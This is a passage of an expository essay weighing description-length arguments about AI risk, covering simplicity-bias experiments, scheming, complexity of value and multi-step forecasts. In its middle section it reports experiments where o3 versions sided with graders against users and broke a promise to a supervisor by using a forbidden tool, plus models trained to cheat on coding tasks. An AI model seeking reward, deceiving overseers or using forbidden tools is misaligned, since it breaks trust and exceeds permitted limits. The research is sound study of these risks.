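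The researchers set the parameters of such a network at random a hundred million times and recorded which table it produced each time. They measured each table's complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), describes the measure. It splits a string into "words", starting a new one whenever it can no longer copy from earlier in the string, and counts the words. For a table of 128 bits, each word adds log2(128) = 7 bits. A table of all zeros has a complexity of 7 bits, and a table with a single 1 somewhere in the middle has three words, or 21 bits.

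When the random parameters came from a fairly narrow bell curve, the probability of a function f was roughly 2^-K(f), where K is the Lempel-Ziv measure. This has the same form as the universal prior. If the formula held exactly, the all-zeros table would be 2^14, or about 16,000, times as probable as a particular table with one exception.

A function with a probability below about 2^-27 turns up, on average, less than once in a hundred million samples, too rarely to measure its probability. For more complex functions, the evidence therefore comes from groups of functions with the same complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability of about 2^-K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity should be about equally common. Mingard and colleagues found that the distribution across levels was nearly flat.

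### Weakening the bias

Earlier studies had found a similar bias but couldn't change it much, so some other property might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues used units whose behaviour becomes chaotic when the random parameters come from a wider bell curve. With a curve eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But there were so many more complex functions that the random networks mostly computed those.

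We can see why by writing the probability of a function of complexity K as 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. All functions of complexity K together then have a weight of about 2^((1−α)K). The factor per bit from the simple-goals argument is b = 2^α.

| α | Factor per bit, b | Weight of all functions with K = 120, relative to all with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 1,024 |
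| 0.7 | 1.62 | about 1,100,000,000 |
| 0 | 1 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

With α at 0.9, a random network is 2^90 times as likely to compute one particular 20-bit function as one particular 120-bit function, but it is a thousand times more likely to compute some 120-bit function than some 20-bit one.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half of any table. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other half. Networks with the stronger bias did well when the correct table was simple, and those with the weaker bias did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex tables.

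The networks' errors also differed. Over a thousand runs, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the correct one, while the weakly biased network tended to find functions that were too complex. In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a complexity limit. Results were best when the limit equaled the complexity of the correct table. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network, which rarely found the more complex functions this allowed.

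More layers and a wider bell curve also made networks worse at classifying new handwritten digits and small photographs. The tables for these tasks are much too large to compress in the same way, so the researchers instead estimated how densely the boundaries between categories were packed.

These experiments are good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise from simple data. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the network being small, because a calculation for infinitely wide networks closely matched the results. But Mingard and colleagues are trying to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training algorithm introduces. They also studied only classification, where a network learns from correct answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards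 a model for the results of its actions, may have different biases.

### Does training resemble random drawing?

How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on how closely gradient descent resembles drawing parameters at random until a setting fits the data. Mingard and colleagues tested this by calculating how often random drawing would produce functions of each complexity, given the training data. The prediction matched the main trends in what gradient descent found, for three tables and several sizes of training set. They also cite an earlier comparison, across many datasets and network designs, in which gradient descent and random drawing roughly agreed.

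This supports a factor of about 2 per bit, much larger than Carlsmith's explanation from spare parameters would suggest. But the bits here measure the complexity of a table of outputs, while the 50 bits in the argument about schemers were the length of a pointer to a goal inside a network. A schemer that never finds an opportunity to act produces the same outputs as an honest model. If it does find one, its table contains exceptions, which usually make a table more complex. The result would therefore slightly favour honest models if we applied it directly to schemers. A defender of the simple-goals argument would reply that the relevant length is that of the algorithm that produces the table, which this experiment didn't measure.

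Earlier work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues compared good and bad solutions by the width of the regions around them in parameter space, rather than by description length. To get networks that overfit badly, they added a second objective that rewarded wrong answers on further examples. The good solutions lay in wide regions, where small changes to the parameters did little harm, and the bad ones lay in narrow regions.

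When a model has many parameters, a small difference in width between two regions of parameter space makes a huge difference in volume. If one region is 10 per cent wider than another in each of 10,000 directions, its volume is 1.1^10,000 (about 10^414) times as large. Ordinary training therefore hardly ever ends in the narrower region, even if that region is close by.

This measurement is a small-scale version of the count that Hubinger and Belrose disagreed about, because a region's volume is the share of parameter settings it contains. It doesn't depend on whether good solutions also have short programs. Nobody has compared schemers with honest models in a similar way, which would require examples of both in a network large enough to scheme.

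### One kind of simplicity among many

The formula 2^-K resembles Solomonoff's prior, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that the link may be worth exploring. Sterkenburg objects that they have found only one particular bias, which resembles the preferences of one popular compression method. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat this bias as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. A network, like any learning method that can be run in practice, has assumptions that suit some data and not others. Sterkenburg sees identifying the bias as only the first step in finding out which data it suits.

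The small size of the experiment strengthens his objection. The complexity of a 128-bit table can't be much more than 128 bits on an ordinary machine, since a program can always list the table. But the invariance theorem limits the disagreement between two reference machines only to within the length of an interpreter, and Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck takes 829 bits. At this scale, the theorem allows two machines to rank the tables in completely different orders, so there is no single "true" Kolmogorov complexity for the Lempel-Ziv measure to approximate.

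The finding isn't circular, though, because the researchers took their measure from data compression, and it could have failed to match what networks do. Other measures gave similar results. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* describes one that counts the operations in a short logical formula for the function. Another counts how often the output changes when one input bit changes.

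Complexity measures that give similar results for most functions can still give different results for a particular one. The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A Python program for it takes a line or two. But written as a list of the cases in which it returns 1, the usual form for such formulas, parity on seven inputs needs 64 cases and can't be shortened. Changing any single input also always changes the output. Parity is therefore one of the simplest functions by program length, but one of the most complex by formula length or by sensitivity to input changes. It is notoriously hard for ordinary networks to learn, so Anna can't assume that networks tend to learn a goal because it is short in Python.

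### Simple outputs that hardly ever appear

Even with a suitable measure, the theorem connecting simplicity with random parameters sets only an upper limit on an output's probability. Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues, who helped establish this limit, found that many simple outputs are far less probable than it allows. In a 2020 paper, they explained when this happens.

Suppose a procedure turns random inputs of n bits into outputs, and that a share P(x) of the inputs produce the output x. Someone who knows the procedure can identify one of these inputs p by first describing x and then giving p's position in the list of inputs that produce x. The description of x takes K(x) bits and the position takes about n − log2(1/P(x)) bits, so, up to a constant,

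K(p) ≤ K(x) + n − log2(1/P(x)).

If x were as probable as its simplicity suggests, log2(1/P(x)) would equal K(x), and an input p that produces x could be an ordinary random string. If x is d bits less probable than that, every input that produces it must be compressible by about d bits. So simple outputs with low probability come only from unusually simple inputs.

Inputs that can be shortened by d bits are rare, since they make up at most about one string in 2^d. Outputs that fall at least ten bits short of the limit therefore have a combined probability of roughly one in a thousand, up to a constant factor. Dingle and colleagues tested their bounds on RNA folding, a simple type of computer and a perceptron, which is a single-layer network.

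This result helps explain why randomly sampled functions lie close to the predicted line, since the exceptions hardly ever turn up in a sample. It doesn't help Anna much, because she didn't sample at random. She picked a particular kind of function, a schemer's, because it seemed simple. It could easily be one of the exceptions, and she can't tell from its length whether it is.

### Measuring whether models seek reward

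More recent experiments test for motives directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is a reward-seeker, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

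To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its own graders reward, the difference between the copies measures how much beliefs about the graders control behaviour. The researchers needed two copies because documents about a coding style might make a model use it more for other reasons.

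They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a forbidden tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool.

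| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

To check the method, the researchers also tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Beliefs about the grader had an average effect of 86 percentage points in one of them, up from 33 in the unmodified model. The effect rose far less in the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

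The researchers in this experiment expect reward-seeking to grow because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many different environments, and because newer models understand their situation better. Neither reason depends on description length. We could restate the first in terms of simplicity, since one general rule might take fewer bits than a separate habit for every task, but nobody has measured those bits.

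The experiment also can't test whether schemers have an advantage over other reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker whether it wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, as a schemer would, so the late version of o3 could be either.

These results come from a large commercial model, so they bear more directly on frontier systems than results from 128-bit tables do. But o3 is several generations old, and these versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor reading the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of graders in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. However, a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

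The trend may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. If training always tended to favour reward-seeking, the effect should have appeared in both models, unless Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce it.

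### Predicting which traits spread

Several groups have tried to use equations from the study of evolution to predict how common a trait will become. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn an average of 0.4. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The Price equation, in its simplest form, gives this change as the covariance of the trait with reward, divided by the average reward. Here that is 0.05/0.5, or ten percentage points.

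A trait can spread this way even if the grader doesn't score it, provided it tends to occur in good answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model with a fixed list of possible answers. The researchers kept the reward the same in every run and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. Positively correlated traits spread, negatively correlated traits declined, and the equation closely matched both changes. The paper also applies the equation to small language models.

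Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general way to separate the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

A simple calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose training consists of 10,000 batches, and each batch in which a trait is useful adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of its odds. Reward-seeking is useful in every batch, so it gains 100 in total. With only one environment, a habit suited to it also gains 100, and whichever trait was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten equally common environments, a habit suited to just one of them gains only 10. Reward-seeking then gains 90 more than any such habit, or about 130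 bits, which would easily overcome a 50-bit disadvantage at the start.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however improbable it is at first, provided that what a model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to the others.

Description length could affect such predictions through the starting odds, and a large enough disadvantage at the start could be decisive. The equations stop applying when a trait is too rare, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a trait appears in one answer out of 2^50, a training run with a hundred million answers will almost certainly never include it, so the trait won't spread, however useful it would have been.

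In practice, researchers measure how common a trait is instead of deriving it from the length of a program. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting the effects of reinforcement learning from how often a language model shows a behaviour just beforehand and how much better that behaviour scores than the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between prediction and result. The same constant also helped them predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These forecasts do not use complexity. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about graders, exams and cheating, so a behaviour can be common at the start because people often write about it, even if its description is long.

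### When several motives score equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) applies similar reasoning to motives. Anything inside an AI model that influences its actions gains influence if those actions lead training to strengthen it. Reward-seekers do well by this standard, as do schemers that cooperate in order to gain power later and suitable mixtures of narrower drives that happen to produce high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that strict reward-seekers, which want a high score in their current task, are only one of several similar possibilities, and that the others are at least comparably plausible.

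Since all of these can score equally well, selection can't determine which one results. The outcome then depends on how probable each was before selection began, and Mallen and Shlegeris allow that a preference for simplicity could affect those probabilities. A description-length argument might therefore still help predict the outcome. If a schemer and a reward-seeker gain the same amount in every batch, training doesn't change a 50-bit difference that existed between them at the start.

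But such an argument needs the right measure of length and the right factor by which each extra bit lowers the odds, and the experiments on small networks provide these only for tables of outputs. The sampling method in *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't provide them either. It can show how often a model cheats before reinforcement learning begins, but it can't show the odds of a well-behaved schemer at that point, because such a schemer produces the same samples as an honest model.

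## Arguments from the complexity of human values and from long chains of premises

Even if training never produces a schemer, an AI system might openly pursue goals that leave out most of what people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has long argued that we should expect this, because human values take so much information to describe that no powerful system will end up with them by accident. Anna could use this argument to support her scenario. Ben could reply that her scenario needs many separate things to go wrong, and that multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. Neither argument depends much on the length of a program, although Yudkowsky explicitly mentions Kolmogorov complexity and Ben's reply sounds like a preference for shorter stories about the future.

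### Wishes that leave something out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that resets time until a specified outcome happens. You use it when your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The machine doesn't understand English, so you identify her with a photograph and tell it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition excludes one bad outcome but leaves many others, because you also care about much else, including her health, her state of mind and the family dog.

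Yudkowsky writes that all the judgments you would make have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, but that doesn't make it small. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopedia, makes the same point with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship. According to the article, nobody could encode this list in a page of Python, though we can't be certain of this without a more exact theory of what values are.

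The choice of reference machine barely affects this claim. If your values take a million bits in the byte version of binary lambda calculus, they take at least 999,171 in Brainfuck, because a Brainfuck interpreter written in that version takes only 829 bits. A language could make them short only by having most of them built in. The choice mattered for Anna and Ben because they were comparing two long descriptions that differ by a few bits, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that one description be long.

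The difficulty comes in the next step. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* infers from the high Kolmogorov complexity of human values that "a random AGI is highly unlikely" to maximise them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with at least human ability across most kinds of work.)

### The length of a target and the chance of hitting it

If a process drew goals from the universal prior, it would draw a goal that takes 10,000 bits to describe with a probability of about 2^-10,000. But computers routinely copy files of many millions of bits without an error, even though coin tosses would almost never produce any of those files. The description length of a goal is the amount of information that has to get from people into the AI system, and whether it gets there depends on the process that transfers it.

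Suppose that human values take 10,000 bits and that some process gets each bit right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each bit right | Chance of getting all 10,000 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2^-10,000 |
| 99% | about 2 × 10^-44 |
| 99.99% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | 99% |

The inference about a random AGI assumes that the top row applies. Length still matters in the other rows because a longer target requires a more reliable process, but we can't tell which row applies from the length alone.

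The table also assumes that a single wrong bit ruins everything, which is a separate claim usually called the fragility of value. Some omissions would be disastrous, as the burning building illustrates, but a system that cared slightly too little about chamber music might still produce a very good future. Complexity doesn't imply fragility, since a detailed photograph takes millions of bits and we can alter thousands of them without anyone noticing.

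Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly cause human extinction if anyone built it with "anything remotely like current techniques". They would not need the condition about current techniques if the description length of human values were enough to establish the conclusion. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. If the comparison holds, it is evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended goals, however many bits it takes to describe human values.

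### Values that a system already understands

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that language models have made part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said it was hard to write an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a language model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

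One commenter argued that code which calls GPT and asks it what is good is very short, so pointing to roughly human values now takes very few bits. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary of his argument. In other words, K(values) may be enormous while K(values|language model) is small. Barnett also quotes an older Arbital article suggesting that a procedure for working out human values from the evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves. According to that article, as of 2017 nobody had proposed such a procedure that survived its first critics.

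A critic replied that a very short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That person would understand human values, but the program wouldn't solve any part of the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a person on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model could be part of the AI system and judge every plan as the system considers it.

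Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part had always been making it want those things. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the essay was about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want. Barnett objected that he had never claimed Yudkowsky expected trouble with prediction, and that he was talking about a function people could inspect and use.

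Description lengths contribute little to this exchange. In the illustration of Hubinger's argument about schemers, the developers' objective took 10,000 bits and an instruction for finding it in the world model took 300. If a random process chose the goal, replacing the objective with the instruction would make success 2^9,700 times as likely, but the probability would still be only 2^-300. If developers can reliably give a system whatever goal they choose, either length is probably manageable. Barnett is right that much of the information is now inside the models, but this doesn't determine their goals, as Yudkowsky points out. The remaining dispute is over how much control training gives developers over a system's goals.

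Another commenter suggested comparing the complexity of different goals conditional on the world model, to see which would be simplest to learn in training. That comparison again depends on the lengths of pointers to concepts and on how much each extra bit affects gradient descent, which is still an open question.

### Preferences and mistakes

An AI system could try to learn what people want by watching what they do. Suppose Ben eats cake every afternoon. He may want to lose weight and lack willpower, or he may simply want cake. To tell which, the system has to separate his preferences from his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behavior can give badly wrong answers.

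Armstrong and Mindermann use three mathematical objects to describe a person. The policy π gives the person's action in every situation. The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume that the system already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn from watching the person.

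Every reward function fits some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. So without some assumption about how rational Ben is, the system can't rule out any account of what he wants. It also can't avoid the risk of a bad result, because whatever it does, under some reward function that fits Ben's behaviour it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

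A preference for short descriptions might be expected to help, but three absurd pairs are always among the shortest.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
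| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always chooses the worst |

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits, which has n bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a short routine then turns π into any of the three absurd pairs. If these steps take at most c bits, each absurd pair has at most n + c bits, so it is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair.

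A second result concerns Ben's preferences turned upside down. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that first reverses the reward it receives and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If a sensible account of Ben's goals and how he pursues them fits his behaviour, so does an account in which he wants the opposite and acts against what he wants. Reversing both his goals and the way he pursues them adds only a few bits, so the two accounts have nearly the same length.

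"Nearly" needs some care, since a difference of c bits can change the odds greatly. If c is 20, the shorter of the two accounts could be favored by a million to one. But the theorem doesn't identify the shorter one, which may depend on details such as whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest item in a list or the smallest. An AI system that chose between Ben's values and their opposite on that basis would be relying on an arbitrary feature of the programming language.

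Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the choice of language matters. In a language rigged to favour the sensible pair, as Ben's machine was rigged to favour his theory, the simplest explanation would be the right one. Their proofs therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those in which the routines for building the absurd pairs are short.

To conclude that Occam's razor picks a wrong answer, they also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to reproduce the size of each such effect as an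 error, while the absurd pairs don't treat these effects as errors. Views of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and within the same person from one occasion to another, so a sensible pair includes choices that behaviour alone doesn't determine.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that this shows only that the sensible pair is complicated, and that the pair might still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program for everything Ben does is a million bits long and works by running a sensible planner on his real preferences. The absurd pairs are built from the policy, so they would have to contain that program plus a few extra bits. A search through all programs in order of length would then find the sensible pair first. The theorem allows this, because it only limits how much longer the absurd pairs can be.

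Kokotajlo added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. An empty starting state and a "law" listing everything that happens would together describe the history of the universe. This absurd description is also only slightly longer than the shortest one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of nature.

Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and that a system can predict Ben perfectly without separating his preferences from his mistakes. He also argued that a sensible pair of planner and preferences yields both the policy and the size of each bias, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both. Nobody has found a simple way to calculate people's biases from their behaviour. But if Kokotajlo's supposition is correct, the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the planner and the preferences,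 and including the biases adds almost no length.

The answer therefore depends on how human brains work, which neither of them claimed to know. Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor would prove insufficient, partly because a better theory of the brain may not divide it into a planner and a reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose solving this by giving the system some "normative assumptions" about what counts as a preference or a mistake. People must already share assumptions like these, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. A language model trained on human writing can probably reproduce many of those judgments, which supports Barnett. But treating its answers as the truth about what Ben wants is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the only argument about values that needs Kolmogorov complexity, and it concerns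 how an AI system could learn what people want and doesn't give a probability for any AI future.

### Four premises and 6 per cent

Ben's reply to Anna was that her scenario requires too many things to go wrong. One blogger, in an essay that sets out to state the case for AI catastrophe as briefly as possible, uses four premises and gives each a rough probability:

- People build superintelligent AI within the next decade: 50 per cent.
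- It pursues long-term goals: 60 per cent.
- Its developers fail to give it the goals they want: 30 per cent.
- It then kills everyone or does something similarly bad: 70 per cent.

The result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, or about 6 per cent. The blogger considers this concerning because few people would accept a 6 per cent risk of death on a car journey. Ben might cite the same figure as a reason to expect his own scenario.

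This is the conjunction rule again, with each probability conditional on all the earlier premises, so the result doesn't depend on description length. A later deadline in the first premise could change the result. If it raised the chance of superintelligence to 90 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, the result would be about 11 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying one half by itself six times gives 1/64, a little under 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets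 put Trump's chance of nomination at 75 per cent.

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses Silver's low estimate of Trump's chances to warn against this style of reasoning in general, which he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". According to Arbital, a low estimate might still have been reasonable in August 2015. The more likely mistake was in the later stages. If Trump won the early contests, Silver must have misjudged the voters, and Trump's later chances would be much better. People find it hard to revise their beliefs enough in response to a victory they are only imagining.

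Forecasters may also list a stage that isn't necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. People also dislike extreme probabilities, and if they rarely assign more than 80 or 90 per cent to any single step, anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

Defenders of the method point out that the multiplication itself is correct. Imagine a large jar of sweets that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first hundred sweets are all blue is 1/3, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. With the right conditional probabilities, the calculation is therefore 1/3 × 1 × 1 and so on. Multiplying 1/3 by itself a hundred times gives practically zero only because it ignores this dependence. Critics of the four-premise estimate therefore need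 to say which of its numbers is wrong, not just name a fallacy.

### How the number of steps depends on the cutting

We can regroup the four premises into two, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. With the blogger's numbers, the first has a probability of 50 per cent and the second 12.6 per cent (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), so their product is still 6.3 per cent. But somebody who had never seen the longer version, and was asked directly for the probability of the second premise, might well say 30 or 40 per cent.

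We can also split the story into more steps, for instance by dividing the failure to give the system the right goals into failures to notice the problem, to fix it and to hold back the system. The table compares the result of assigning 50 per cent to every step with the probability each step would need to keep the total at 6.3 per cent.

| Number of steps | Total if each step gets 50% | Probability each step needs for a total of 6.3% |
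|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 71% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 84% |

How an argument is divided into steps does not affect the result if a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, but it almost completely determines the result if the forecaster gives every step a similar probability.

A forecaster who gives each step a 50 per cent chance assigns a story of n steps a probability of 2^-n, which in effect treats the number of steps as the story's description length. But the number of steps depends on the vocabulary used to tell the story, as the length of a sentence does.

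We could avoid this by giving each premise log2(1/p) bits, where p is its conditional probability. The blogger's four premises then take 1, 0.74, 1.74 and 0.51 bits. These add up to about 4, and regrouping the premises doesn't change the sum. But these bits measure only what Carlsmith called trivial simplicity, so they can't give Anna or Ben a new reason to change the estimate.

### Many ways to fail

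Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, reverses Ben's objection. He puts the chance of catastrophe from AGI within our lifetimes at more than 90 per cent, and was puzzled that people thought he was predicting a narrow sequence of misfortunes. He argues that survival requires a long sequence of successes. There has to be a workable way to use AI safely, enough time to carry it out, and governments that don't obstruct it. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that builds AGI first has to recognise a real solution, keep its technology from leaking and respond to warning signs.

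Soares anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy himself. He accepts that these successes are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others. So he also accepts that the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances.

Correlation can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity becomes highly competent about AI. In that case each of three necessary things goes right with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. Seen separately, each has an 18 per cent chance, and multiplying three of those gives 0.6 per cent. The correct figure is

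0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 per cent, about 13 times as much. It stays below 10 per cent mainly because competence is improbable in this example. Soares says much the same about his own view. What could overturn it, he writes, is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. As evidence that this won't happen, he cites the American government's response to COVID-19.

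His list of requirements therefore matters less than it seems to. It also omits a premise that the blogger made explicit. One commenter complained that Soares assumes an AI system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, which the commenter thought quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar for machines, and that AI went from first beating a professional Go player to being unbeatable by professionals in about a year. Soares also allows that some requirements can substitute for others, so that a very good technical solution, for instance, might make up for a badly run organisation.

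Arguments that combine many possible routes to an outcome have the opposite bias to arguments with many premises, an objection raised in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If there are ten independent routes to disaster and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 40 per cent. If a forecaster overestimates and gives each route 10 per cent, the result is 65 per cent, and adding more routes pushes it closer to 100 per cent.

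Whether a story looks like a chain or a set of alternatives depends on which outcome we write down. "Everything on this list goes right" is the negation of "something on this list goes wrong", so a forecaster with consistent probabilities gets the same answer from both. Neither Ben's description of a takeover as a chain nor Anna's description of survival as one changes the chance of a takeover. They would do better to find the steps where they disagree most. Most readers of the blogger and Soares probably disagree most about how likely developers are to give a powerful system the goals they intend.

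### A forecast with hundreds of details

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, narrates the arrival of superintelligence month by month, with invented companies, spies and political decisions, and has two endings. By the conjunction rule, a story this detailed is almost certain to be false as a whole. If it contained only 50 independent details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.5 per cent.

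AI 2027 doesn't dispute this. It presents its scenario as a best guess at how things might go, and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. It argues that, as with military war games, working through a complete story reveals questions and connections that separate estimates miss. A later note explains that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

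The most likely year can still be improbable. If 2027 had a probability of 15 per cent and no other year had more than 12, it would be the best single guess but would still have an 85 per cent chance of being wrong. The most likely story can be even less probable. To estimate the probability of a particular feature, a reader can ask what share of the plausible alternatives have it. The blogger with the four premises cites *AI 2027* only for the claim that superintelligence is quite likely within a decade, which could be true even if nearly every event in the scenario turned out differently.

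## What a description-length argument can change in a decision

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to learn why well-informed people disagree so much about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people with opposing views. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in the subject. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

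The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100. The table gives each group's median forecast for this and two other questions, and the gap between the two groups' odds in bits.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% | 8.4 bits |
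| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% | 7.7 bits |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 bits |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.3 bits |

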